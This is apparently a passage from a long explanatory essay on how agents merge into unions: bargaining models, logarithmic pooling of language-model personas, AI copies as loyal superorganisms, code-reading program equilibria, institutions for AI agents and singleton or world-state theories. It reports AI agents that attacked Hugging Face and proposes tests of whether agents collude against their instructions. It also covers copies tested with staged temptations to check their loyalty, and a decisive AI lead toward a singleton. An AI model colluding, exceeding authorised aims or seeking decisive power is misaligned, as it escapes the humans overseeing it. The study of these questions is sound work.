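A commenter on the 2025 proposal argued that the cake example underestimates how much agents with truly linear utilities can gain from a union. Suppose that each year Alice and Bob's resources can make either 12 cakes of Alice's kind or 10 of Bob's, or else 10 of Alice's or 12 of Bob's, with equal probability. If they always split the resources in half, each gets an average of 5.5 cakes a year. If they instead give everything to the person whose kind they can make more of that year, each averages 6, so Alice should welcome the union even though she gets nothing in some years.

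Ngo agreed with the arithmetic but thought the deal would fail outside an ideal world. Each party has a reason to lie about how hard their cakes are to make. Anyone who learns they will get no more cake has a reason to leave. An outsider could also change the result by offering a discount on one kind of cake.

Another commenter pointed out that two merging agents would not want a deal if another were better for both. Under standard assumptions, any deal that cannot be improved for both maximises some weighted sum of their utilities. If the set of possible deals has a curved edge, as it does when each slice is worth less than the last, the right weights determine a single deal. The agents need a coin toss only where the edge is straight. This is a strong reply to the cake example, because most agents probably care about more than one thing, with diminishing returns. It leaves open how the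 agents would discover the right weights if they could lie.

Another objection is that a coalition might turn into a single maximiser by choosing one member at random to lead it. Ngo answered that this usually leaves the members worse off. With square-root utilities, a random leader gives Alice and Bob an expected utility of 0.5 each, while sharing the cake equally gives them 0.71. With linear utilities both methods give 0.5, so his answer doesn't apply to the case he used to introduce his proposal. He also accepts that a coalition and a single maximiser might behave alike if they could plan well enough to foresee every contingency.

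### A theory of agents made of agents

*Hierarchical Agency* (2024), by the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit, calls for a mathematical theory that covers a group and its members at once. He wrote it as a conversation with the AI model Claude. Agents often consist of other agents, as states consist of citizens and companies of departments. Kulveit thinks we understand such systems roughly as well as people understood conflict before game theory, when generals, gamblers and moralists each knew something about strategy but nobody had a common mathematics for it.

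Kulveit wants the theory to meet three requirements. Members and groups must be the same type of mathematical object, so that a group can be a member of a larger group. The theory must be rich enough to describe real situations, such as a company that becomes more agentic by making its employees less agentic. Its objects must also have something like beliefs and goals. He hopes such a theory could eventually define what it means for a group to be kind to its members.

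Harsanyi's group meets the first requirement, since it maximises expected utility as its members do, but his account leaves out conflict between the group and its members. Ngo's procedures allow for that conflict, but a voting procedure is not the same type of thing as a voter. For this reason, Kulveit rejects theories in which agents vote and the result is a contract.

A reviewer who agreed that the question matters but was less sure about the emphasis on hierarchy offered a toy model. In it, a decision shows intent if some beliefs and goals would make it the agent's single best choice. Suppose two agents each choose heads, tails or the toss of a fair coin, and both choose to toss. One may want the results to match and the other may want them to differ, and each may believe that the other would exploit any choice except a toss. Each agent's decision therefore shows intent. But the two tosses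 together produce four equally likely results, and no goal makes that lottery better than every one of the four, so the pair's decision doesn't show intent. If both agents chose heads, the pair's decision could show intent.

The reason is the same as in Diamond's example, where an expected utility maximiser never strictly prefers a coin toss to the better of its two outcomes. A union that values fair lotteries would therefore fail this test, even if all its members had designed the union together. This failure may show a problem with the union or with the test.

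### Agents as probability distributions

*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2026) proposes a theory that meets Kulveit's demand for a single type of object. The theory represents an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, assuming that an agent gives high probability to the outcomes it tries to bring about. For example, an agent that likes cats gives high probability to stroking one. A union of agents is also a probability distribution, so it can join a larger union in the same way.

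An agent's utility for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome. Lee and colleagues chose this measure because language models learn by increasing the logarithm of the probability they give to their training text. To form a union, they multiply the members' probabilities together:

P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ / Z.

Each β is a member's weight, the weights add up to one, and Z is the number that makes the union's probabilities add up to one. This is logarithmic pooling. Taking logarithms turns the product into a weighted sum of utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem, but the union gives every outcome some probability instead of picking the one with the highest total. If any member with a positive weight gave an outcome zero probability, the union would too, so each of these members would have a veto over outcomes it found completely unacceptable.

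The alternative is linear pooling, which averages the members' probabilities. This amounts to picking a member at random and letting it decide, so no member has a veto.

An agent benefits from a union if its expected utility is higher under the union's distribution than under its own. Lee and colleagues ask when a union can benefit every member.

### Why two outcomes are not enough

With only two outcomes, A and B, no union of two agents with different distributions can leave one better off without making the other worse off. Suppose an agent gives A a probability of p and the union gives it q. The agent's gain is then

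(q − p) × ln(p/(1 − p)).

An agent that leans towards A gains only if the union leans towards A more strongly than the agent does. But the union's probability always lies between those of its two members. If one member gives A a probability of 0.6 and the other 0.9, a union with equal weights gives it 0.79. The first member gains about 0.08 and the second loses 0.25. If the members lean in opposite directions, both lose.

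Linear pooling cannot benefit every member, regardless of the number of outcomes. An average of several distributions is at least as spread out as those distributions are on average, and any extra uncertainty reduces the members' gains. The weighted sum of their gains is never above zero, so if one member gains, another must lose.

With three or more outcomes, logarithmic pooling can make every member better off. Suppose two towns both mainly want the river to stay full. The upper town's second choice is a mill on its own stretch, and it strongly opposes one on the lower stretch. The lower town has the reverse preferences about the two mills.

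| | Full river | Upper mill | Lower mill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper town | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Lower town | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.9375 | 0.03125 | 0.03125 |
| Linear pool | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

These numbers are illustrative and do not come from the paper. We find the equally weighted logarithmic pool by taking the square root of the product of the two probabilities in each column, which gives 0.90, 0.03 and 0.03. We then divide each result by their sum, 0.96. Each town's expected utility is about −0.358 under its own distribution, −0.318 under the logarithmic pool and −0.445 under the linear pool. Multiplying favours the outcome on which the towns agree, because each town's low probability for the other's mill lowers that mill's pooled probability.

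### What holds for larger unions

Some agents can never form a union that benefits them all. Lee and colleagues prove that for any number of members there are distributions for which every choice of positive weights leaves someone worse off. They also prove that no agent can strictly benefit from joining a union that gives every outcome the same probability. But when a union does benefit all its members, this doesn't depend on exact numbers, because any distribution close enough to the union's own can also arise from a union that benefits everyone in it.

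The theory also describes unions within unions. If the upper town is itself a union of fishermen and millers, the two factions can replace it without changing the larger union, provided the town's weight is divided between them in the right way. But the town can benefit from the river union while its millers, or even both factions, lose. A town's consent to a union is therefore weak evidence that its residents would consent.

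Lee and colleagues also treat a language model as a union of personas. Some users have reported that training a model to be helpful can make it easier to draw out the opposite character, which they call the Waluigi effect after Luigi's video game rival. In the theory, giving a helpful persona more weight moves the whole distribution in one direction. If the model must stay close to its original behaviour and no other friendly persona loses weight, an opposing persona has to gain weight to compensate. The researchers also prove that, for the same small amount of change, a trainer can reduce bad behaviour more by bringing out the hostile persona and then suppressing it than by strengthening the helpful one alone. These results concern small changes in an idealised model, whose personas need not correspond to anything a researcher could find inside a real network.

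### What the theory counts as a benefit

The theory uses one set of probabilities to represent both what an agent expects and what it wants. It cannot describe a town that thinks a flood is likely but dreads it, because the high probability the town assigns to the flood would count as a desire for it.

The measure of benefit is also peculiar, because the upper town could do better by it without any partner, just by aiming more single-mindedly at its favourite outcome. If the river were certain to stay full, each town's expected utility would be −0.105, far above the −0.358 it gets under its own distribution. Much of the gain from the union arises in the same way, since the union gives the full river a higher probability than either town did. It is less clear whether the towns gain anything they could get only from each other.

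Logarithmic pooling also does not reward honesty, which was Ngo's main requirement for a union in 2025. Suppose the upper town falsely reports a probability of 0.0001 for the lower mill instead of 0.01 and adds the difference to its own mill. The union then gives the lower mill a probability of only 0.003, and the upper town's expected utility, measured by its true distribution, rises from −0.318 to −0.198. The theory takes the members' distributions and weights as given, so it cannot account for false reports or predict which unions agents would form if they could lie, threaten one another or leave.

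## How does unification differ when the agents are AI systems?

AI systems are programs, so their owners can copy them, whereas a firm cannot hire the same trusted person a thousand times. Other programs can also, in principle, read AI systems, but members of a human union can lie about what they want because nobody can look inside their heads. Designers can also build a group's rules into the computers on which its members run.

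### A workforce of copies

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considered emulations, a kind of AI that nobody has built. An emulation is a software model of a particular human brain, accurate enough to do that person's work. Shulman expected competition to favour superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. He extended the argument to other intelligent programs in a talk the same year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*.

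A superorganism could get more work out of the same computers. An owner could save an emulation at its sharpest, start a copy from that file whenever a short task came up, and delete the copy afterwards. If the emulation answers 15 letters an hour at its best but averages 5 over a day that includes tiredness and sleep, this triples its output. An emulation that cared about its own survival would try to escape from such a job, but a member of a superorganism would accept it. Copies have a relatedness of 1, so under Hamilton's rule a sacrifice is worthwhile whenever it helps the other copies more than it harms the one making it.

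Deleting copies would also keep the members loyal. The owner could test some copies with staged temptations, then use other copies of the same file for real work. Experience might change a copy's values, so the owner would replace each copy before its values drifted far.

Some agents might agree to this. Shulman points to a survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and slightly fewer thought that the traveller dies. Someone who thinks the traveller survives might regard being deleted in the evening and replaced by a copy from that morning as no worse than forgetting the day. Others might accept deletion for a cause, as some soldiers accept death.

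A few such people would be enough, because market competition would multiply their copies. If owners can copy workers freely, they will keep adding copies until wages fall to the cost of running one. Suppose that cost is $10 an hour, and each member of a superorganism produces $12 of work an hour while other emulations produce $10. The superorganism can bid $11 an hour for computer time, and the others can no longer afford to run.

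### Economies of scale

*AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (Dai, 2019) makes a related argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can. Large firms can spread their fixed costs over more customers, but the cost of coordinating employees rises faster than their number, so firms tend to stop growing eventually. If every worker were an AGI that tried to do what the chief executive wanted, the firm would avoid nearly all the costs that come from differing values, such as monitoring staff and working around office politics.

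Mergers could bring further gains. Suppose one company owns the only sawmill on a river and another owns the only boatyard. The sawmill spends $20 cutting the timber for each boat. Nobody buys a boat at $100, and each dollar off the price sells one more. If the companies are separate, the sawmill makes the most profit by charging $60 for the timber, and the boatyard then makes the most by charging $80 for the boat. A merged company would supply its boatyard with timber at cost.

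| | Separate companies | Merged company |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a boat | $80 | $60 |
| Boats sold | 20 | 40 |
| Combined profit | $1,200 | $1,600 |

The owners and the customers both gain. Human companies can merge too, but Dai thinks internal conflict eventually outweighs such gains, whereas copies of an AGI could ask one another for their true costs and expect honest answers. If output is all that matters, he sees no reason why copies of one AGI should not run an entire economy.

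Rohin Shah objected in the comments that some problems of large organizations have nothing to do with values. At the large companies where he had worked, he shared the company's goals, but its plan was too big and complex for him to understand. AI copies with a shared goal would still need to learn what the others had found out. Dai replied that divisions could run almost as separate firms, under a chief executive who stepped in only when coordination was worthwhile. Shah came to agree that conflicts of interest hurt firms more than communication problems do. He still expected competition law to stop companies from growing without limit, and worried more about governments.

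Neither had data on firms run by AGI. Dai himself notes, as a reason for caution, that many Western intellectuals once concluded from theory that central planning would outperform markets.

### How copies can come apart

The economist Robin Hanson replied to Shulman in *Shulman On Superorgs* that copies who learn different jobs will diverge. It may be impossible to merge an emulation that spends a year on contract law with one that spends it on bridge design. An owner who keeps returning to a single saved copy avoids this, but loses what the specialists learned. The copy that is best on average may also be much worse at each job than the best specialist.

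Hanson thinks that property rights, contracts and trade could secure most of the gains more easily than shared values could. For example, a copy could be created under an agreement that its life will end when it can no longer pay for its computer time. He accepts that copies with the same training would find it easier to work together, but expects this to make organisations only somewhat larger, not close to world-sized. Dai answers that an AGI, unlike an emulation, could probably let its copies specialise without changing their values. The argument for very large firms depends on this guess about how an AGI might be built.

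Copies with identical goals can still be rivals if those goals refer to the copy itself. For example, two copies of a program that wants money in its own account will want money in different accounts. They would not have this conflict if the program wanted the river to be full of fish. Shulman notes that even a selfish emulation has a reason to remove such conflicts. If it is about to split into two copies and cares equally about both, it will want each copy to care about the other as much as about itself.

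*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) warns that copies also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each of the river authority's three wardens is right 90 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 97 per cent of the time. If the wardens are copies that always err together, the majority is right only 90 per cent of the time, and the authority learns no more from all three than it would from one.

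### Programs that read each other

Even agents with different goals might cooperate if they could check each other's code. Suppose two people each decide whether to let the other use their spare disk space. Sharing lowers the owner's payoff by 1 and raises the other person's by 3.

| | Other shares | Other refuses |
|---|---|---|
| You share | 2 | −1 |
| You refuse | 3 | 0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the other does, each person does better to refuse, so both get 0 when they could have had 2. They play only once, so neither can punish the other's refusal later.

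In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) supposes that each person instead submits a program that can read the other's before it chooses. If both submit the same program, which shares when the two texts are identical and refuses otherwise, then both share. A person who switches to a different program is refused and gets at most 0 instead of 2. Neither person can gain by switching, so the pair of programs is an equilibrium in which both cooperate, even though the game is played only once.

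Tennenholtz proved a more general result for any number of players. Any outcome the players can produce is the result of some program equilibrium if it gives each player at least as much as the worst outcome the others could force on that player, however well that player responded. Each program contains the agreed plan and a punishment for whoever submits a different text.

The agreement can still be unfair. If you always share your disk and the other person shares theirs only 40 per cent of the time, you get 0.2 on average and they get 2.6. You would get 0 by refusing, so matching programs can enforce that deal as firmly as an equal one. Two programs that always refuse to share are also an equilibrium. Reading code solves the problem of trust, but the players still have to bargain over which program to submit.

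### Proofs in place of matching text

Exact matching is brittle because one extra space in a program would make the two texts differ, and the programs would then refuse to cooperate even if they behaved identically. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study programs that look for a mathematical proof of what the other will do. One of them is called DUPOC, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It searches all proofs up to a certain length and cooperates only if it finds one showing that the other program will cooperate with it. The other program can be written in any language, because the proof is about what it does.

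No program can exploit DUPOC if DUPOC's proof system is sound, because DUPOC cooperates only when it has found a proof that the other program cooperates.

Two DUPOCs can cooperate even though each is waiting for proof that the other will. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic about proof systems that can do arithmetic and reason about their own proofs. If such a system can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true", it can prove P. Let P be the claim that both programs cooperate. If there were a proof of P, each program would find it and cooperate, which would make P true. The system can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it can prove P. Both programs find that proof and cooperate if they search far enough. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses the logic of provability to build programs that cooperate in this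 way without having identical code.

The same theorem implies that a program that looks more cooperative can end up defecting against a copy of itself. CUPOD cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. Now let P be the claim that two CUPODs both defect. If there were a proof of P, each would find it and defect, making P true. By the same steps, a proof of P therefore exists, and both programs do defect if they search far enough. Critch and colleagues argue that such surprises make it unsafe to judge a design by how cooperative it appears.

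The limit on proof length matters too. A CUPOD that considers only proofs of up to ten characters will cooperate with a program that always defects, because no proof that the program defects is that short. With a limit of a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, it would find one. Checking every possible text of that length is infeasible, but real proof-finding software takes shortcuts.

Programs can also simulate each other, but if the simulated programs run simulations too, the process may never end. One solution is a program that cooperates outright 5 per cent of the time and otherwise copies what its simulated opponent does, so a chain of simulations stops after about 20 steps on average. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2025) shows that simulation can't secure every agreement that Tennenholtz's programs can, unless the programs have access to the same random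 numbers.

### Building a common successor

Two AI systems that could verify each other's promises might merge into one. *trade or merge?* (Dai, 2008) compares them with two companies. Companies that trade have to bargain, enforce contracts and put up with each other's secrets, while companies that merge have to keep managers and staff working for the merged firm instead of for themselves. Dai suggests that AI systems could avoid both sets of problems by jointly building a third system to pursue a weighted average of their goals, and giving it everything they own. The weighted average has the same form as the sum in Harsanyi's theorem.

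Each side would have to check that the design contains the agreed goals and weights, then watch the construction to make sure the machine runs only that design. Dai thinks this is easier than finding out what code an existing system is running, because both sides can watch the new one from the start. Each side would also have to confirm that the other has handed over all its resources and kept no hidden copy of itself.

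The handover is risky if one side has to go first. The builders could reduce the risk by programming the successor to serve only the side that has transferred its resources, and to adopt the joint plan once both have. Then neither side loses by going first. The two sides would still have to bargain over how much weight the joint plan gives each of them.

Shulman describes a more limited arrangement for two governments run by rival superorganisms. They could send joint teams, with copies from each side, to inspect both territories for treaty violations. Any member could raise the alarm independently. The team's messages would be short and public, making it hard to pass on secrets in code. Both sides would also regularly return the inspectors to an earlier saved state so that they forgot what they had seen, which isn't possible with human inspectors.

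### Why language models do not fit this picture

Programs like DUPOC are short, and their code determines what they will do. A language model's code mainly describes how to multiply large tables of numbers, and the model's behavior depends on billions of those numbers, called weights. No known method can reliably read the model's goals from its weights, and no one has a practical way to prove from them that a large model will keep a promise.

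Two companies could check that they were running identical weights, a modern form of Tennenholtz's matching. But a model's behaviour also depends on its instructions, memory and tools, so these would have to match too. Companies with different models couldn't use this method. A merger is even less feasible, because the builders would need to extract each model's goals before averaging them, and those goals may not form a separable part of the network. A model also can't make permanent promises if its owner can retrain it.

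Language models could still use simple programs to make commitments. Two of them might each pay a deposit into a short program that returns the money only when both have delivered what they promised. Both could read the whole program. It would bind them only as far as they or their owners cared about losing the deposit, but nobody would need to know the models' goals.

### Törnberg's seven principles

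If we can't verify the agents, we can still design the rules for how they interact. Törnberg thinks AI researchers have concentrated on individual agents and neglected these rules. He draws seven principles from research on human institutions, including Elinor Ostrom's studies of communities that manage shared resources, and applies them to scientific journals in which AI agents write and review the papers.

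| Principle | Possible rule for a journal | Possible problem |
|---|---|---|
| Members contribute to what they share | Agents earn the right to submit papers by reviewing others | Careless reviews written for credit |
| Authority is accountable and open to challenge | Editors keep their posts by performing well, and authors can appeal | Established editors entrench themselves |
| Separate functions stay separate | One judgement of whether a paper is sound, another of how much attention it deserves | Poor coordination between the two |
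| Judgements are diverse and independent | Reviewers run on different models and judge before they confer | Useful information spreads more slowly |
| Criticism leads to correction | Rewards for replications and for finding errors | Pointless challenges |
| Humans set the direction | People choose the goals and agents choose the methods | Agents chase whatever is easy to measure |
| The institution learns | People compare rules and revise them | Rules that work alone may fail together |

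Some of these rules matter more for AI agents than for people. A human reviewer normally can't escape a bad reputation, but the owner of an AI agent can replace it with a copy under a new name. Törnberg would therefore hold the person or organisation that runs the agent responsible. He addresses shared errors with the principle of independent judgement, because a second opinion from another copy of the same model adds little.

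He does not assume that principles drawn from human history will work for AI agents, and treats them as hypotheses to test.

### One constitution for agents from many makers

*Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) proposes rules for settings where agents from different companies have to share equipment. Suppose a building has ten flats, each with a heating agent that may draw up to 8 kilowatts, and a supply cable that can carry 60. If every agent draws its full 8 kilowatts on a cold evening, together they draw 80 and overload the cable, even though each agent would pass a safety test on its own.

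A constitution, in Ghoroghi's sense, must meet four conditions. It must bind all the agents in the building, whoever made them. It must control how people and agents can change lesser rules, such as tariffs and temperature limits. It must be harder to amend than those rules. A mechanism separate from the agents must enforce it while they run. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, by contrast, is a way to train a single model to follow written principles, and it doesn't govern other companies' models.

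To enforce the constitution, Ghoroghi would use a digital twin, a computer model of the building that sensors keep up to date. The twin would check each command before it reached the boilers and valves, and block any that broke the rules. Blocking a command works whatever the agent wants, whereas a fine deters only an agent that cares about losing money. The same method would be much harder to apply to agents that only exchange messages, because they send no commands to physical equipment that could be blocked.

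The model of the building could be wrong, so Ghoroghi wants someone to audit it and residents to have a right of appeal. Better enforcement also would not remove the difficulties of bargaining. He cites a theorem that Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983. When a buyer and a seller each privately know what a deal is worth to them, in general no set of rules can ensure that every worthwhile deal goes ahead without an outside subsidy or without leaving someone worse off than if they had not taken part. This applies to a landlord's and a tenant's AI agents as much as to the landlord and the tenant. Ghoroghi's paper is a research agenda and reports no trial showing that such a constitution works.

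### How to test the rules

With AI agents, researchers can come close to changing only a population's rules and keeping everything else the same. They can't do this with countries, which differ in their people, resources and history as well as their laws. Törnberg proposes experiments on matched populations of agents that use the same models and tasks under different rules. To test compulsory reviewing and independent judging, for example, researchers could run some populations with neither rule, some with each rule alone, and some with both. Comparing the four groups would show whether the rules help or hinder each other.

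Törnberg would give the populations separate scores for what they can do and for whether they stay within their authorised aims. Researchers could test ability by planting known errors in papers and counting how many the agents catch. They could then give the agents a chance to coordinate against their instructions and see whether they resist it. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face might have scored well on ability but badly on staying within their authorised aims.

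He reports no results from such trials, but he runs MoltJournal, a journal for AI research agents that applies five of the principles and publishes its rules and decisions. He declares this as a competing interest. The journal can show that programmers can build these rules, but it can't show that the rules improve the science without a similar journal that uses different ones for comparison.

Some experiments with language models have already compared arrangements simpler than constitutions or penalties, by changing what agents could see or say. Itkin's count of opinions helped large groups follow the majority, but most openly available models did worse in the game of red and blue when neighbours could talk. These results suggest that a small change in the rules can have a large effect, and that a change that sounds helpful can do harm.

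A trial with many AI agents can provide less evidence than its size suggests. A thousand copies of one model in one population influence one another and share errors, so they are closer to a single observation than to a thousand. To learn whether a rule works for AI agents in general, researchers would have to repeat the trial in many separate populations, with models from several makers.

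## Is a single world order the likely end point?

Researchers can run many populations of AI agents under different rules, but they cannot rerun world history to see how often people, states and machines end up under a common authority. Writers who expect a single world order therefore argue from long historical trends, or from theories about why a world of separate states cannot last.

### Bostrom's singleton hypothesis

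Nick Bostrom's singleton hypothesis is that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. He thinks this is more likely than not.

He starts with the growth of societies from bands of foragers to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and now regional alliances. If the trend continues, it ends in a single order. Better technology for surveillance, communications and lie detection could help by making a large domain easier to govern. A group that made a breakthrough in AI, or in building machines from individual molecules, might also gain a large enough lead to stop everyone else from catching up.

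People may come to want a singleton if problems such as arms races get worse. Bostrom notes that the League of Nations and the United Nations each followed a world war, and he thinks a war fought with weapons of mass destruction could speed up the process. But the same history gives reason for doubt, because even after wars that killed tens of millions of people, governments set up bodies that could neither tax anyone nor overrule a great power. Bostrom also mentions forces that work against a singleton, such as encryption, which makes central control harder, and resistance from people who think the risks outweigh the benefits.

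A singleton need not look like a government. A superintelligent machine might prevent wars and leave everything else alone, almost unnoticed. If all advanced cultures came to hold the same basic values, Bostrom would count them as one agency. He would also count a moral code that everyone follows as a singleton, if it coordinates the world's behaviour closely enough. Such a code could spread if it required followers to favour one another. Suppose a river town has to give up 40 tonnes of fish a year to follow the code, but each other town that follows it gives fellow followers discounts worth 10 tonnes. Once five towns follow the code, even without a council ordering them to join, all the other towns gain by doing so.

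This breadth makes the hypothesis easier to satisfy than a prediction of world government. Two hundred independent countries that enforced the same strict code could count as a singleton, even if each kept its army.

Bostrom thinks the main advantage of a singleton is that it could solve problems that separate states cannot. If it existed before anyone gained a decisive technological lead, it could also share the benefits more equally. The main danger is that nobody outside a bad singleton could correct it. Even a good one might need costly extra layers of bureaucracy, and trying to create one by force could start a terrible war. These dangers do not show that a singleton is unlikely, since people often fail to prevent things that are bad for them.

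### Wendt's world state

Alexander Wendt, whom *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) calls perhaps the most influential American theorist of international relations, makes a much stronger claim. His *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (2003) predicts a worldwide monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. Countries could keep their own laws, cultures and even armies, but none could lawfully go to war on its own authority. A completed European Union would count as a world state if it covered the world.

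Wendt's argument is teleological: it explains a process by the end towards which it develops. A kitten does not try to become a cat, but it will become one unless illness or death prevents it. This does not require the future to cause the present. A marble dropped into a bowl comes to rest at the bottom wherever it started, because the sides slope that way. In Wendt's theory, anarchy, the absence of any authority above states, similarly pushes states towards a world state.

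Under anarchy, states cannot count on anyone else to defend them, so they compete to develop better weapons, and war becomes more destructive. Wendt draws on the political scientist Daniel Deudney, who argues that more destructive weapons favour larger political units. For example, artillery helped late medieval European monarchs defeat feudal lords. Nuclear missiles can now destroy even a large state in one attack. Deudney concludes only that this makes integration more likely.

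Wendt agrees that fear of war is not enough. Nuclear powers may prefer to deter one another indefinitely, and each may refuse to disarm first even if all would be safer under a common authority. He therefore adds a second force, the struggle for recognition, which he takes from the philosopher Hegel. Recognising people here means accepting them as independent persons with rights, whether or not one admires them. A master who denies a slave this standing must constantly guard against revolt, and gets little satisfaction from the respect of someone he considers worthless. Wendt concludes that only mutual recognition is stable in the long run.

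Groups want recognition too, and borders limit it. As long as a state may decide for itself to go to war, it can kill foreigners simply because they belong to another country. Wendt concludes that nobody is fully recognized until a common authority can enforce that recognition.

### The five stages

Wendt describes five stages on the way to a world state, and gives a reason why each of the first four cannot last.

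| Stage | What states accept | Why it is unstable |
|---|---|---|
| System of states | Nothing; they may conquer one another | Conquered peoples revolt, and equal rivals wear each other out |
| Society of states | Each state's right to exist, but limited wars are allowed | Wars grow costlier, and citizens resent dying when their state's survival is not at stake |
| World society | Peaceful settlement of disputes | Nobody has to help the victim of a state that breaks the peace |
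| Collective security | A duty to defend any member under attack | A state can leave and rearm, so everyone's safety depends on its goodwill |
| World state | A common authority over organised violence | None, in Wendt's view |

Wendt admits that the last step is the hardest to justify. Great powers can already protect themselves, so they have little to gain from accepting an authority above them. He expects their position to weaken as smaller states acquire more destructive weapons or merge into new great powers. At that point, he thinks, rational leaders would rather satisfy other countries' demands for recognition than live with growing threats. But they might instead tighten their borders, build better defences and rely on deterrence, as great powers did during the Cold War.

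The theory allows for setbacks. Wendt thinks that if the Axis powers had won the Second World War and ruled without recognising the peoples they conquered, those peoples would eventually have broken away and the process would have resumed. In the published article, he guesses that a world state will emerge within 100 to 200 years, but he puts a question mark after the figure, and the theory doesn't depend on it.

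Repeated attempts make an outcome inevitable only under certain conditions. Suppose the world has a 5 per cent chance of forming a world state in any century. If a world state can never break up, the chance that one exists passes 50 per cent after about 1,350 years and 99 per cent after about 9,000. But if a world state also has a 5 per cent chance of breaking up each century, then in the long run the world will spend only half its time under one. And if humanity has a 5 per cent chance of destroying itself in each century before a world state forms, there is only an even chance that one will ever exist.

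Wendt sets aside outside shocks such as an asteroid or a plague, much as one might say that a kitten will grow up if nothing kills it. Nuclear war is harder to set aside because, in his theory, the competition that pushes states to unite also produces weapons that could kill their people first.

### Would people's choices matter?

Wendt helped to found constructivism, which explains world politics largely by the ideas and identities that people create together. In *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, Shannon (2005) accuses him of abandoning it. Shannon argues that if people make the international order, they can change its direction, so a constructivist should consider a world state possible but never inevitable. Shannon also identifies a tension in Wendt's theory, which relies on people to struggle for recognition but treats the result as fixed whatever they choose.

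Wendt had already argued that people's choices determine the route to a world state and how long it takes. In his exchange with Shannon, he adds that thinking about the end point makes people more aware of how their daily actions bring it closer or hold it back, gives them hope, and supports the belief that groups can decide their own fate. This is a fair answer to the charge that his theory encourages passivity. It does not answer Shannon's main objection, because in Wendt's theory people still cannot choose whether a world state eventually forms.

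Heikki Patomäki, a political economist at the University of Helsinki, thinks the world tends towards global institutions but has no fixed end point. *World statehood* (Patomäki, 2023) treats statehood as a matter of degree, so the world might acquire a common tax on greenhouse gases or a world parliament without acquiring a world army. He thinks the tendency exists because shared dangers give people reasons to create such institutions, but it depends on people acting on those reasons. Other forces work against it. For example, inequality and insecurity can strengthen nationalist parties, and governments may try to shift their economic problems onto other countries by running large trade surpluses.

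In *Emergence of World Statehood*, Patomäki calls Wendt's account of recognition instructive but criticises his idea of a world state as too narrow, because such a state would control only violence and leave most other global problems alone. Patomäki's open-ended account is easier to reconcile with a history of both unions and break-ups, but it predicts much less, since a new global institution would count as evidence for the tendency towards world statehood and a collapse could count as evidence for the forces against it. In *Theory as time travel*, a review of Patomäki's book, Morgan (2024) also asks what one has to assume to say that civilisation tends to progress at all.

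### Putting a date on it

Some researchers have tried to predict when a world state will form by extrapolating past trends. Robert Carneiro, the anthropologist who explained early states by conquest, estimated that the world had 600,000 independent political communities in 1000 BC. When Wendt wrote in 2003, there were fewer than 200. Carneiro projected that only one would remain by about AD 2300.

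The projected date of a single world polity depends heavily on how one extends the trend. Between 1000 BC and 2003, the world lost an average of about 200 communities a year. At that pace, the last 200 would have merged within a year. If the number instead fell by the same percentage each year, it would halve every 260 years, and a single polity would remain in about AD 4000.

| Assumption | Date of a single polity |
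|---|---|
| The same number disappear each year | about 2004 |
| Carneiro's projection | about 2300 |
| The same percentage disappear each year | about 4000 |
| The trend since 1946 continues | never |

The last row reflects the growth in the number of countries from 76 in 1946 to 193 in 2002, as Alesina, Spolaore and Wacziarg count them, or about 1.7 per cent a year. If that rate continued until 2300, the year in which Carneiro expected a single country, there would be roughly 27,500. This figure is not believable, but it comes from the same method as Carneiro's prediction.

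Rein Taagepera, an Estonian political scientist, measured how much land the largest polities have held over the last 5,000 years. His projection puts a single world polity more than a thousand years later than Carneiro's does. Projections from land area are just as sensitive to the choice of data. The Persian Empire covered about 5.5 million square kilometres in 500 BC, and the British Empire covered about 35.5 million in 1920. If the largest polity keeps growing at the average rate between those dates, it will cover all the land outside Antarctica in about AD 3650. But the British Empire is gone, and Russia, the largest country today, covers only about 17 million square kilometres. If we project from Persia and modern Russia instead, the date moves to about AD 6600.

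The long decline in the number of polities is still good evidence that polities tend to become larger. It is much weaker evidence that the remaining 200 states will merge, because nearly all past mergers happened while other powers remained outside the merged state. Counting countries can also miss integration, as with the members of the European Union, which count as separate states although they share a court and a parliament.

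### Despotism and the balance of power

Immanuel Kant feared that a universal monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" and finally collapse into anarchy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) explains that he based this fear on the view that laws lose their force as a government extends its range. He preferred a federation of independent republics that preserved one another's freedom. He still regarded a world republic as the ideal, but thought it could not be achieved under existing conditions.

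The risk of despotism is a reason to avoid a world state, but it makes one less likely only if people act on that reason or if despotisms do collapse. Kant's point about distance is somewhat weaker now, since a command that once took weeks to reach a distant province takes less than a second. Wendt answers that a despotic world state would not be the end point, because people denied recognition would keep struggling for it. His argument assumes they could still resist, which better surveillance might prevent.

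The political scientist Kenneth Waltz offered a more direct reason to expect many states to survive. States that let a rival become too strong risk losing their independence, so the survivors tend to be those that ally against the strongest. Coalitions stopped Napoleon and Hitler. But such resistance can fail, as it did in China, where the state of Qin had conquered its six main rivals and united the country by 221 BC.

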